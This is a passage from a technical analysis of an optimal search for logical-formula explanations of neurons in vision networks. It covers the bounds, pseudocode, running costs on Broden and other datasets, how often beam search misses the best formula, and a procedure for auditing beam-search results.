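| I_U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I_C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| E_U | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E_C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

### The bound for each connective

La Rosa and Gilpin first consider continuations that use only one connective. Let F be the formula so far, and let N_U and N_C be the numbers of unique and common locations where the neuron fires. The counts of F at common locations may be known only as a range, so the table uses the largest possible intersection, max I_C(F), and the fewest possible extras, min E_C(F).

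| Continuation | Largest intersection | Fewest extras |
|---|---|---|
| OR only | min(I_U(F) + Top_t(I_U), N_U) + min(max I_C(F) + Top_t(I_C), N_C) | max(E_U(F) + min E_C(F), Bott_1(E_U) + Bott_1(E_C)) |
| AND only | min(max I_C(F), Top_1(I_C)) | 0 |
| AND NOT only | I_U(F) + min(max I_C(F), N_C − Bott_1(I_C)) | E_U(F) |

The path bound is the largest intersection divided by the sum of the fewest extras and the number of locations where the neuron fires.

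The OR row describes an ideal case in which every new concept adds firing locations that F misses and no new silent ones. The result can't have fewer extras than F, because OR never removes a location.

AND removes every unique location, so only the common intersection of F can remain. What remains also cannot exceed the common intersection of any concept added to F, which is why the bound uses Top_1. At best, the added concepts remove all the extras.

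AND NOT keeps all of F's unique locations, including the silent ones. At best, it removes every silent common location and keeps every firing one. The Bott_1 term matters only if every concept covers some of the common firing locations in the same image, which almost never happens in real data.

A continuation can also mix connectives. For a mixed path, La Rosa and Gilpin take the largest intersection and the fewest extras that any of its connectives allows. For example, if a path mixes OR and AND, they take the intersection from the OR row and the zero extras from the AND row.

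This bound is valid but looser than necessary, because AND removes F's unique intersection and the bound still includes it. La Rosa and Gilpin derive a tighter version for this mixture and conclude that it would make little difference. Top_t(I_U) is usually much larger than one formula's unique intersection, so removing that intersection hardly lowers the total.

The last possibility is that the formula takes no more concepts. Its bound is then the ordinary bound from four counts.

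### A score that is already certain

The search also computes a lower bound for each path, by combining the smallest intersection with the most extras. With S_U and S_C for the numbers of unique and common locations where the neuron is silent, the quantities are:

| Continuation | Smallest intersection | Most extras |
|---|---|---|
| OR only | max(I_U(F) + min I_C(F), Bott_1(I_U) + Bott_1(I_C)) | min(E_U(F) + Top_t(E_U), S_U) + min(max E_C(F) + Top_t(E_C), S_C) |
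| AND only | 0 | min(max E_C(F), Top_1(E_C)) |
| AND NOT only | I_U(F) | E_U(F) + min(max E_C(F), S_C − Bott_1(E_C)) |

Every formula on the path scores at least the resulting value. The highest lower bound found anywhere becomes the threshold, and the search can discard any path whose upper bound is below it. In an example from the slides, four concepts have these ranges:

| Concept | Lower bound | Upper bound |
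|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| C2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| C3 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Cm | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The threshold is 0.31, from C2, although C1 might lead to a higher score. A fifth concept with an upper bound of 0.30 could not reach that threshold, so the search could drop it without building any formulas from it.

Like an error in an upper bound, an error in a lower bound can make the search discard the best formula. In some places, the paper swaps the unique and common terms in the AND NOT entry for the most extras, though one of its derivations gives the entry correctly. On a dataset without overlaps, the swapped version would treat a formula as if it had no extras. A concept that covers 20 of 100 firing locations and 80 silent ones has an IoU of 20/180, or 0.11, but the swapped version would give it a lower bound of 20/100, or 0.20, which could set the threshold for discarding formulas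 too high.

### The steps of the search

The optimal search is a best-first search. It keeps a list of unexplored possibilities, called the frontier, and always continues with the one with the highest upper bound. Each entry in the frontier is a formula together with the connectives it may still use.

```
for each concept c:
    measure the four counts of c
    for each path p from c:
        add (c, p) to frontier, with bounds from dataset totals
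threshold = highest lower bound so far
remove entries whose upper bound is below threshold

while frontier is not empty:
    take the entry (F, p) with the highest upper bound
    if its bounds come from dataset totals:
        recompute them image by image
        put the entry back in frontier
    else if p means "stop at F":
        build the mask of F and compute score(F)
        best = the higher-scoring of best and F
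        threshold = max(threshold, score(F))
        update entries that share a part with F
    else:
        for each concept c not in F and each op allowed by p:
            for each path q from (F op c):
                add (F op c, q) to frontier, with bounds from totals
    raise threshold if a new lower bound is higher
    remove entries whose upper bound is below threshold

return best
```

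The search first gives each new entry a quick bound computed from dataset totals. When an entry reaches the front of the frontier, the search computes a more precise bound image by image and returns the entry to the frontier. If the new bound is much lower, other entries move ahead of it.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested each level alone. The frontier grew orders of magnitude larger when they used only dataset totals. Using only image-by-image bounds shrank it by just 50,000 or so entries per neuron, and the extra time for each estimate cancelled the gain.

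Scoring a formula exactly also gives the exact counts of its parts. Suppose the search has just scored "(A AND B) OR C", and the frontier contains "(A AND B) OR D" with a bound that is too high because the overlap of A and B was uncertain. The search now replaces the range for "A AND B" with the exact counts, which may reduce the bound enough to discard the entry. La Rosa and Gilpin call this backpropagation, though it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name for training networks. It updates 2,000 to 3,000 entries per neuron on average and saves considerable time on Broden, especially without a graphics card. On the simpler datasets it gives no benefit or even slows the search.

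Two further steps deal with formulas that are written differently but have the same mask. The first uses the distributive laws. For example, "(A OR B) AND C" is equivalent to "(A AND C) OR (B AND C)", but the bounds of the two forms can differ. Suppose A covers 10 common firing locations, B covers 5 and C covers 12, and A never overlaps C. The upper bound on the intersection is min(10 + 5, 12) = 12 for the first form but only min(5, 12) = 5 for the second, because "A AND C" is empty. The search keeps the form with the smaller bound.

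The second step is to record the entries explored at the current bound and skip any repeats. Equivalent formulas often have equal bounds, so they tend to reach the front one after another. The program clears the record whenever the bound changes, which keeps it short. Checking the whole frontier for duplicates would take too long because the frontier is a heap, a data structure that finds its largest element quickly but is slow to search for anything else.

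The published pseudocode can discard the best formula in a tie. It returns a refined entry to the frontier only if the entry's upper bound is strictly above the threshold. If the counts determine a formula's score exactly, its upper and lower bounds are equal, so the best formula would set the threshold and then be discarded for not exceeding it. Keeping entries whose upper bound equals the threshold avoids this. The pseudocode also omits a step, included in the slides, that raises the threshold after a formula is scored exactly.

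### The six-location example

The maximum length is three, so a formula with a single concept can be extended by two more. At first, the highest lower bound is 2/4, the score of c2 alone. Each of the three concepts has at least one mixed path with an upper bound of 1, so the search has to expand all three concepts.

The table lists the 12 different formulas of length two, with each formula's score and highest path bound for one more concept. A real run would generate them in order of their bounds rather than all at once.

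| Formula | IoU | Highest path bound |
|---|---|---|
| c1 AND c2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| c2 AND c3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| c1 AND NOT c3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| c3 AND NOT c1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| c2 AND NOT c3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| c2 AND NOT c1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| c1 OR c3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| c2 OR c3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| c1 OR c2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| c1 AND c3 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| c3 AND NOT c2 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| c1 AND NOT c2 | 0 | 3/5 |

Beam search ranks these formulas by the second column, and the optimal search ranks them by the third. "c1 OR c3" has the second-highest score, but no formula built from it can score above 2/3.

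The counts for "c1 AND c2" determine its score exactly, so its lower bound equals its score, 2/3. The search raises the threshold to 2/3 before it builds any formula's mask.

The formula "c1 AND c3" covers one common firing location and two common silent ones. Joining a concept with OR could raise the common intersection to at most min(1 + 2, 2) = 2 and the unique intersection to at most min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, but the two silent locations would still be covered. The bound for OR is therefore (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 3/5. For AND and AND NOT, it is 1/3. All three bounds are below 2/3, so the search drops the formula and its continuations.

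"c3 AND NOT c1" covers only the one unique firing location. Adding a concept with OR could raise the common intersection to min(0 + 2, 2) = 2, while the unique intersection stays at 1 and there are no extras. The bound is (2 + 1) / (3 + 0) = 1, so the search must keep the formula even though its own score is 1/3.

Four formulas have a bound of 1, in each case from the OR path. Adding the remaining concept with OR gives:

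| Formula | Bound from counts |
|---|---|
| (c3 AND NOT c1) OR c2 | 3/4 |
| (c1 AND c2) OR c3 | 3/5 |
| (c1 AND NOT c3) OR c2 | 1/2 |
| (c2 AND c3) OR c1 | 2/5 |

The first of these raises the threshold to 3/4, and its exact score is also 3/4. The search then expands the formulas whose path bounds equal 3/4. Their OR continuations reach only 1/3, so the search stops with an empty frontier. It has built the mask of one of the 75 formulas.

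The path bounds in this example are loose. For "c1 AND c3", the only concept left to add is c2, and adding it with OR gives a score of 1/3, while the bound is 3/5. The bound is too high because it combines the best value of each count, even when those values come from different concepts. Here it uses the unique intersection of c3, which is already in the formula, and counts zero extras for the new concept.

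### Why the result is the best formula

Let G be the allowed formula with the highest score, s. At the start, the frontier contains G's first concept with a path that permits G's connectives. This entry's upper bound is at least s because the entry covers G. The threshold never exceeds s, because some allowed formula scores at least as high as the threshold and none scores higher than G. So the search cannot remove the entry.

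When the search expands the entry, one of the new entries leads to G, and the same argument applies to it. This continues until the search scores G or another formula with the same mask that has replaced G. The number of formulas is finite, so the frontier eventually becomes empty, and by then the search has scored a formula that reaches s.

In most of their proof, La Rosa and Gilpin check the two claims this argument depends on: that no upper bound is too low and that no lower bound is too high. They check each connective first, then the mixed paths, then the versions that use dataset totals.

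The proof requires connectives that cannot produce a 1 from two 0s, since otherwise the four counts do not give the true IoU. It also requires that no shortcut in the program discard the best formula. For example, La Rosa and Gilpin mention skipping paths when one side of a formula has no overlap with the neuron's mask. This is safe if the side without overlap is the formula so far, or a new concept that would be joined with OR or AND. But a new concept that covers only silent locations is ideal for AND NOT, so a program that skipped those as well would no longer be guaranteed to find the best formula.

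### What the guarantee costs

La Rosa and Gilpin ran the optimal search on 50 neurons of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts. The averages per neuron are:

| Dataset | Exact scorings | Entries expanded | Estimates | Seconds | Plain beam search, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 1 | 100 | 778 | 0.08 | 2.77 |
| ADE20K, extended | 1 | 4,915 | over a million | 91 | 450 |
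| Broden | 47 | 354,000 | 128 million | 5,768 | 5,929 |

No concepts overlap in Cityscapes or the extended ADE20K, so the bound on a complete formula equals its score. The first complete formula to reach the front of the frontier must therefore be the best, so the search scores only that one. On Cityscapes, this search is faster than the beam search guided by counts, which takes 0.17 seconds, but on the extended ADE20K it takes about eight times as long as the beam search.

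On Broden, the search takes a little over an hour and a half per neuron, while exhaustive scoring would take an estimated 54 years. Most of the search time goes into 128 million estimates, which take at most 45 microseconds each on average. Building and scoring a mask takes 0.11 seconds, about 2,400 times as long, but the search does this only 47 times, for a total of about five seconds.

Since Broden has only 1,198 concepts, nearly all of the 354,000 expanded formulas must have two concepts. The total is about 8% of the 4.3 million possible two-concept formulas. A beam search with a beam of five expands five of them.

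La Rosa and Gilpin describe the optimal search's running time as comparable to that of plain beam search, also called exhaustive beam search. On ResNet-18, the average times differ by 161 seconds, much less than the optimal search's standard deviation of 1,297 seconds. The optimal search is somewhat slower on AlexNet and DenseNet-161. The comparison uses a beam of five. Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten, which would roughly double the time of plain beam search and make the optimal search clearly faster on ResNet-18.

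The comparison with bound-guided beam search is much less favourable. For a layer of 512 neurons on one graphics card, the ResNet-18 averages on Broden give these totals:

| Search | Time for 512 neurons |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 34 days |
| Plain beam search | 35 days |
| Beam search guided by counts | 18 hours |
| Beam search guided by MMESH | 15 hours |

The optimal search would take a little over four days on eight cards. Anyone who could run plain beam search in 2020 can run the optimal search now, but it still takes about 56 times as much computing time as the fastest method that returns the same answer as beam search.

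### Where the search slows down

La Rosa and Gilpin found from records of the search that it behaves much like a breadth-first search, which tries all formulas of one length before any longer ones. They attribute this to the Top values, which dominate the path bounds and greatly overestimate what another concept can add. When almost every short formula looks worth extending, the order of exploration saves little work.

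The image-by-image version of Top can overestimate the intersection because it chooses the best concepts separately for each image. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 common locations in a picture of a kitchen and 10 in a picture of a street. A formula that covers none of these locations can add one more concept with OR. "Kitchen" would cover the first 10 and "street" the other 10, but no concept covers all 20. The image-by-image bound uses "kitchen" in one picture and "street" in the other, so it allows an intersection of 20, while the bound from dataset totals allows only 10.

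The image-by-image bound is never looser than the other bound for a single complete formula, but this example shows that it can be looser for an OR path. Both bounds are safe, so a program could keep the smaller one.

Broden makes this weakness worse because its scene labels cover whole images. In any image with a scene label, the image-by-image bound assumes one added concept could cover every firing location. If every image had a scene label, the bound for an OR path would be N / (N + E) regardless of how well the formula matched the neuron, where N is the size of the activation mask and E is the fewest extras the formula could have. The bound could then exclude a formula only if E were more than 11.5 times N with a threshold of 0.08, or more than 24 times N with a threshold of 0.04.

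The search can therefore be much slower for low-scoring neurons. La Rosa and Gilpin report that this can happen on Broden when a neuron's best IoU is below 0.04, or when the neuron does not specialise in anything the concepts describe. Many formulas then have similar scores, and the threshold stays too low to separate them. Low scores may also explain the slower times on AlexNet and DenseNet-161, where the best formulas have an average IoU of about 0.05 and 0.04, compared with 0.08 for ResNet-18. La Rosa and Gilpin generally advise against using the optimal search on neurons below 0.04, since it is debatable whether such a poor description needs to be optimal.

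Overlapping annotations also slow the search. Broden has about 1.4 times as many concepts as the extended ADE20K and 2.8 times as many formulas, yet the search takes 64 times as long. When few locations are unique, most counts are ranges instead of exact values, so bounds are higher and fewer paths fall below the threshold. According to La Rosa and Gilpin, AND NOT adds the most work in the later stages because it can extend almost any formula. For example, a search may have to consider excluding each colour in turn from a formula that has little to do with colour.

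Longer formulas are the most serious obstacle. Each additional concept raises t, which raises the Top values and brings the path bounds closer to 1. The published timings stop at length three. If the search had to expand the same 8% of formulas at length three to reach length four, it would do about 3,600 times as much work on Broden and take roughly eight months per neuron. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that guaranteed answers for the ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas would take too long to compute with these bounds.

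### Starting from a beam-search result

La Rosa and Gilpin suggest two ways of combining the methods. One is to run beam search on every neuron, then run the optimal search only on those that score high enough to be worth refining. On Broden, beam search would add about 15 hours to the 34 days for a layer, but the optimal search would skip the low-scoring neurons that take it longest.

The other approach is to begin with the optimal search, switch to beam search if the frontier grows too large, and then use the beam-search result to continue the optimal search. If beam search finds a formula that scores 0.08, the optimal search can immediately set its threshold to 0.08 and discard every entry whose upper bound is lower. This is safe because beam search's formula is one of the allowed formulas, so the best formula must score at least 0.08.

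A higher starting threshold saves memory more than time. A best-first search always takes the entry with the highest upper bound from the frontier. Until the search scores the best formula, the frontier contains an entry that leads to that formula, so every entry the search takes has an upper bound at least as high as the best score. No valid threshold could have removed these entries. Starting with the threshold from beam search therefore shrinks the frontier, but the search still expands nearly the same entries.

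Running beam search first could save time by making the lower bounds unnecessary. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that computing a lower bound as well as an upper one doubles the time per estimate, but they compute both because the threshold would otherwise rise too slowly to keep the frontier small. Beam search already finds the best formula for most neurons. For those neurons, that formula's score would set the threshold as high as possible from the start, so the program could skip the lower bounds. Since estimates take up most of the running time, this might cut the time on Broden by up to half.

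A search that runs out of time can also show how far its answer could be from the best, because no unexplored formula can score higher than the highest upper bound left in the frontier. If that bound is 0.09 and beam search has found a formula that scores 0.08, the best formula scores at most 0.09. With the current path bounds, though, the highest bound would probably stay far above the best formula's score until late in the search.

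## Checking what beam search missed

The optimal search can be used to check beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin ran both on the same neurons, using Broden's concepts, formulas of up to three concepts and a beam size of five, and counted how often the two searches returned different formulas. The results also apply to bound-guided beam search, because it returns the same formulas as plain beam search.

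### How often the two formulas differ

The last three columns of this table divide the differing pairs by kind:

| Network | Neurons with different formulas | Different concepts | Same concepts, different score | Same concepts, same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |

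According to the paper, the first three rows cover every neuron in the network's last convolutional layer, but the running times come from samples of 50 neurons. ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in that layer, so 9% is about 46 neurons. AlexNet has 256, so 23% is about 59.

The published examples fit these rates. La Rosa and Gilpin print the first nine differing pairs for each network, and the ninth belongs to unit 92 in ResNet-18, unit 37 in AlexNet and unit 24 in DenseNet-161. If the numbering starts at zero, nine of the first 93, 38 and 25 neurons have differing pairs, or 10%, 24% and 36% respectively. A sample of 50 ResNet-18 neurons would probably have produced only four or five differing pairs.

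The coverage is less certain for DenseNet-161, whose final layer has 2,208 channels. The published average for the optimal search is 7,699 seconds per neuron, so searching the whole layer would take 197 days on one graphics card. Either La Rosa and Gilpin used many cards, or the 39% comes from part of the layer.

EfficientViT is a newer image network that uses both attention and convolutions. Its row appears only in La Rosa and Gilpin's conference slides, which don't give the number of neurons. The smallest counts that produce its last three percentages are 8, 3 and 1 out of 12. Those 12 neurons would be 26% of a sample of about 46. If the sample was about 46 neurons, the true rate for the layer could plausibly be between 16% and 40%.

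### Three kinds of difference

In most differing pairs, the optimal formula contains at least one concept that the beam formula lacks, and it has a higher score.

In a second, rarer kind, the concepts are the same but the connectives or their order differ, which changes the mask and the score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The optimal formula covers sinks of every colour instead of only white ones. Adding the other sinks raises the score because they contain more than one firing location for every 28 silent ones. La Rosa and Gilpin consider such pairs similar enough that the beam formula is still a faithful description.

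The third kind involves no loss of IoU. Both formulas have the same concepts and the same score, but a reader would understand them differently. La Rosa and Gilpin's example is a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Broden has images of flowers in dining rooms but none of a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas differ only on a case that never occurs:

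| Location | Occurs in Broden | Beam formula | Optimal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower outside a dining room | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Flower in a dining room | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Ball pit outside a dining room | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Ball pit in a dining room | no | 0 | 1 |

The beam formula suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. La Rosa and Gilpin call this "unverified" and regard the other formula as correct. But the other formula implies that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which can't be tested on Broden either. The other formula is less misleading because it applies the exclusion to flowers, where the data support it. Deciding between the two predictions would require new images.

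Three of the 27 published pairs have this form. For unit 91 of ResNet-18, beam search returned "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and the optimal search returned "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. Excluding the sky changes the mask for "pasture", a scene label that covers the entire image, but not the mask for "tent", because a tent and the sky presumably never share a pixel.

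Correcting such formulas doesn't require an optimal search. When B and C never overlap, "(A OR B) AND NOT C" has the same mask as "(A AND NOT C) OR B". A program can check the disjoint matrix to see whether B and C overlap and, if they don't, rewrite the formula that beam search returned.

The third kind should therefore not count as a failure to find the highest score. Keeping only the first two kinds gives these rates:

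| Network | Calculation | Neurons with a lower score than the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% × (0.76 + 0.06) | 7% |
| AlexNet | 23% × (0.93 + 0.05) | 23% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% × (0.73 + 0.00) | 28% |
| EfficientViT | 26% × (0.67 + 0.25) | 24% |

In their abstract, La Rosa and Gilpin describe 10–40% of beam-search explanations as suboptimal. That range includes the third kind, where the beam formula differs from the optimal one but has the same IoU. Judged by IoU alone, which both searches maximise, 7–28% are suboptimal. The difference is largest for DenseNet-161, where about one neuron in ten has an explanation of the third kind.

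### How much score beam search loses

Where the two formulas differ, the average gain from the optimal search is small:

| Network | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These are increases of roughly 5% to 7%. Averaged over a whole layer, the difference is very small because most neurons gain nothing. For ResNet-18, a gain of 0.004 on 9% of neurons raises the layer's mean IoU by less than 0.0004, and for the other two networks the mean rises by less than 0.001. A study comparing the average IoU of whole layers would therefore get almost the same numbers from beam search as from the optimal search.

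The gains vary widely between neurons. The beam and optimal formulas have different scores in 24 of the 27 published pairs. The optimal formula scores less than 3% higher in nine of these 24 pairs and more than 10% higher in ten. The largest relative gain is 23%, for unit 2 of AlexNet, where the score rises from 0.0426 for the beam formula, "(floor AND yellow) OR ballroom", to 0.0525 for the optimal formula, "(yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor".

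Networks with lower scores also have more differing formulas, from ResNet-18, with the highest scores and the fewest differences, to DenseNet-161, with the lowest scores and the most. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible. When no formula fits a neuron well, many formulas have nearly the same score, so small differences in score determine which ones stay in the beam. In seven of the nine DenseNet-161 pairs, even the optimal formula scores below 0.04, the usual cut-off for calling a neuron a detector.

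### Three pairs from ResNet-18

Unit 30 has the largest absolute gain among the published pairs:

| Search | Formula for unit 30 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | (interior balcony OR indoor control tower) OR dinette | 0.0875 |
| Optimal | (table AND dining room) OR interior balcony | 0.1001 |

The beam formula joins three scene labels. The optimal formula is more specific because it picks out the tables in dining rooms, not the rest of the room. Beam search tries every concept on the right side, so it would have found this formula if "table AND dining room" had been in the beam. That part must have ranked below the five formulas the search kept at length two.

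For unit 56, beam search found part of the right description:

| Search | Formula for unit 56 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 |
| Optimal | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |

The optimal formula describes tables and chairs in dining rooms. To reach it from "table AND dining room", beam search would have to add "chair AND dining room", but it can add only one concept at a time. Adding "chair" alone would bring in chairs from offices, kitchens and other rooms. The search added "lamp" instead, so a reader of its formula would think the neuron responds to lamps and would not learn about the chairs.

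The two formulas for unit 45 are almost the same:

| Search | Formula for unit 45 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 |
| Optimal | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |

Both formulas describe houses and roofs, and they differ only in which scene they exclude. The score changes by less than 0.1%. This pair counts as a difference in concepts, just like the pair for unit 30, so the percentage of differing formulas is a poor measure of how wrong the beam formulas are.

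A tiny gain can also come with a larger change in wording. For unit 70, the optimal formula is "(bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit", which scores 0.0611, while beam search found "(bed OR ball pit) OR pillow", which scores 0.0610. Both formulas include beds and ball pits, but a difference of 0.0001 determines whether the explanation also mentions pillows or the colour brown.

### Why formulas with AND and AND NOT get lost

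La Rosa and Gilpin observe that the missed formulas often contain AND or AND NOT, and suggest that beam search has trouble with neurons that specialise in complex scenes. In the 27 published pairs, 25 of the optimal formulas contain one of these connectives. All 25 also contain OR:

| Form of the optimal formula | Pairs | What the beam must keep at length two |
|---|---|---|
| (A OR B) AND C | 11 | A OR B |
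| (A AND B) OR C | 9 | A AND B |
| (A AND NOT B) OR C | 5 | A AND NOT B |
| (A OR B) OR C | 2 | A OR B, A OR C or B OR C |

Beam search can reach a formula that uses only OR, or only AND, from any of three pairs of concepts, so it finds the formula if just one of those pairs stays in the beam. But when a formula mixes OR with AND, the order matters, and the search can usually start from only one pair.

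The necessary pair also tends to score badly on its own. In "(A AND B) OR C", the pair "A AND B" is often precise but covers only a small part of the activation mask, as with dining-room tables for unit 30. In "(A OR B) AND C", the pair "A OR B" covers far too much until C restricts it, as with tables and chairs for unit 56.

Pairs of colours are an extreme case of pairs that cover too much. For unit 7 of DenseNet-161, the optimal formula is "(black OR blue) AND floor", which scores 0.0220. The unit's activation mask covers only 0.5% of all locations. If black and blue together covered 30%, "black OR blue" could score at most 0.5/30, or about 0.017, even if every firing location were black or blue. Beam search returned "(floor AND black) OR swimming pool", which scores 0.0215.

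This pattern is common in the published pairs. In eight of the 11 cases where the optimal formula has the form "(A OR B) AND C", the beam formula begins with "A AND C" or "C AND A". The search found one of the two concepts the neuron responds to when C is present, then used its third concept for something else.

In the exceptions, beam search missed an optimal formula that uses only OR. For unit 39 of ResNet-18, the optimal formula is "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", at 0.0466, but beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", at 0.0435. To miss the optimal formula, beam search must have ranked all three pairs of its concepts outside the top five.

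To estimate the chance of beam search missing a formula of each form, we would also need the forms of the optimal formulas it found, which La Rosa and Gilpin do not report. If most optimal formulas for these networks mix OR with AND, most of the missed ones would too, even if beam search handled every form equally well. The argument about the number of routes suggests that it handles some forms worse than others, but these counts alone cannot confirm that.

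### A wider activation range

The rates so far are for the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and Gilpin also tested 50 DenseNet-161 neurons on a wider range of activations, one of the ranges that La Rosa and colleagues found by clustering. The two searches returned different formulas for 33% of these neurons, compared with 39% for the top 0.5%. Of the pairs of formulas that differed, 68% had different concepts, 25% had the same concepts but different scores, and 6% had the same score.

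The test shows that beam search's misses are not confined to the strongest activations, but it's too small to show whether they become more or less common on wider ranges, despite the smaller total. With 50 neurons, an observed rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 47%. Leaving out pairs with equal scores also makes the rate higher for the wider range, at about 31% compared with 28% for the usual one.

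### Datasets without overlapping concepts

La Rosa and Gilpin limit their claim about suboptimal explanations to datasets with overlapping concepts. For Cityscapes and the extended ADE20K, where no concepts overlap, they report running times but not how often the formulas differed.

Beam search should miss the best formula less often on datasets where concepts don't overlap. Only OR is useful there, so the search can reach the best formula of length three from any of the three pairs of its concepts. Pairs with equal scores but different meanings also matter less, because a program can delete every AND NOT term as meaningless.

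Beam search can still miss the best formula. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations. Concept A covers 30 of them and 50 silent locations, while B, C and D cover 19, 18 and 17 other firing locations and no silent ones. A scores 30/150, or 0.20, and B scores 0.19, so a beam of size one keeps only A. The search ends with "(A OR B) OR C", which scores 67/150, or 0.45. The best formula is "(B OR C) OR D", which scores 0.54.

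A beam of five makes such a failure less likely but does not rule it out. Measuring how often it happens would take little time. At the published average times per neuron, the optimal search would process all 512 neurons of the ResNet-18 layer in under a minute on Cityscapes and in about 13 hours on the extended ADE20K.

### Comparisons that are still missing

The published rates all use a beam of five and a maximum length of three. La Rosa and Gilpin timed their guided beam search with beams of ten and twenty, but did not report how many misses remained. Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten for their original explanations, so the rates for a beam of five may overstate their misses at length three.

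Mu and Andreas also allowed formulas of up to ten concepts, but what beam search misses at that length is unknown because the optimal search would take too long. With longer formulas, beam search has more chances to discard a part of the best formula. However, there are also more ways to describe nearly the same mask, which could keep the loss in score small. The results at length three do not show which effect is stronger.

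Another gap is that the comparison gives only the best formula and the beam formula for each neuron, not how many others score almost as well. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that formulas with quite different concepts can have similar or even identical scores, and suggest returning every formula within a chosen margin of the best. The optimal search could do this by discarding an entry only when its upper bound falls below the threshold minus the margin. It would then have to explore more formulas, and nobody has reported how much longer this takes.

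Miss rates have been published for only one concept set, Broden. A list with fewer colours and scene labels would have fewer overlaps and probably fewer misses. A dataset in which almost every location has several annotations might have more misses, but it would also be the slowest to check. La Rosa and Gilpin mention Mu and Andreas's language experiment as an example of data with few or no unique locations. The ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-161 models were all trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, so their results may not carry over to networks trained for other tasks.

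### Auditing a beam search on a sample of neurons

Anyone who has already run beam search can estimate its misses without running the optimal search on the whole layer. The steps are:

1. Choose the neurons whose formulas matter for the study, for example those above a cut-off of 0.04, and draw a random sample from them.
2. Run the optimal search on the sample with the same activation masks, concept list, connectives and maximum length as the beam search.
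3. For each neuron, compare the two formulas' scores and masks as well as their wording.
4. Report the share of neurons with a lower beam score, the sizes of the gains, and separately the share with equal scores but different readings.

The comparison should use the exact counts of locations in the intersection and the union. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that rounding makes some of their published pairs appear to have the same IoU when the scores differ. A program can avoid rounding by cross-multiplying these whole-number counts, because I₁/U₁ is greater than I₂/U₂ exactly when I₁ × U₂ is greater than I₂ × U₁.

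The optimal formula cannot score lower than the beam formula, so if the optimal search returns a lower score, the two runs used different masks or settings, or one of the programs has an error. A second check is to run the optimal search on a short list of concepts and compare it with an exhaustive search, which should find the same highest score. Ten concepts produce 6,760 formulas of up to three concepts, and a program could score them all in about 12 minutes at the rate measured on Broden.

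The audit estimates the miss rate more precisely when it covers more neurons. At the ResNet-18 average on Broden, 50 neurons take about 80 hours on one card. If five of them have a lower beam score, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%. If none do, the true rate is probably below 6%. With 200 neurons and 20 misses, the range narrows to between 7% and 15%, but the audit takes about 13 days. The sample must be drawn at random from the neurons the result will apply to, because the miss rate may differ between neurons with high and low scores.

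A check that needs less computation is to run beam search again with a much larger beam. If the second run finds a formula that scores higher, the first run missed a better formula. If it doesn't, both runs may still have missed the same one, so this method gives only a lower limit on the number of misses. The program should keep the better formula from the two runs, because the larger beam can occasionally do worse.

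The published pairs also suggest a targeted repair. When a beam formula begins with "A AND C", a program can score "(A OR X) AND C" and "(C OR X) AND A" for every other concept X. On Broden, this takes about 2,400 exact scorings, or less than five minutes per neuron. It would have recovered the optimal formula in eight of the 24 published pairs with different scores, including "(table OR chair) AND dining room" for unit 56. The success rate could be lower on other neurons because the idea for the repair came from these same pairs.

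## Changing the connectives, the concepts or the score

The searches described so far all join annotated concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT, and maximise IoU. Researchers have changed each of these choices. Plain beam search adapts to almost any change, because it only has to build each candidate's mask and score it. A bound-guided or optimal search also needs a bound that is still admissible after the change. If the bound is wrong, the search can discard a better formula and return a worse one without warning.

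### New connectives

Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work. La Rosa and Gilpin credit Harth's *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas* (2022) with adding relative position.

A new connective leaves the four-count form of IoU and the optimal search unchanged, as long as it never outputs 1 when both inputs are 0. But it needs new upper and lower bounds on the intersection and extras it can produce, derived first for one formula and then for a path of further additions. Paths that mix it with other connectives may need their own bounds.

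As a shortcut, La Rosa and Gilpin suggest borrowing limits from an existing connective. If the new connective's mask always lies inside the OR mask, OR's largest intersection is still a safe limit. But an upper bound on the score also requires the fewest extras, and that limit must come from a connective whose mask always lies inside the new one.

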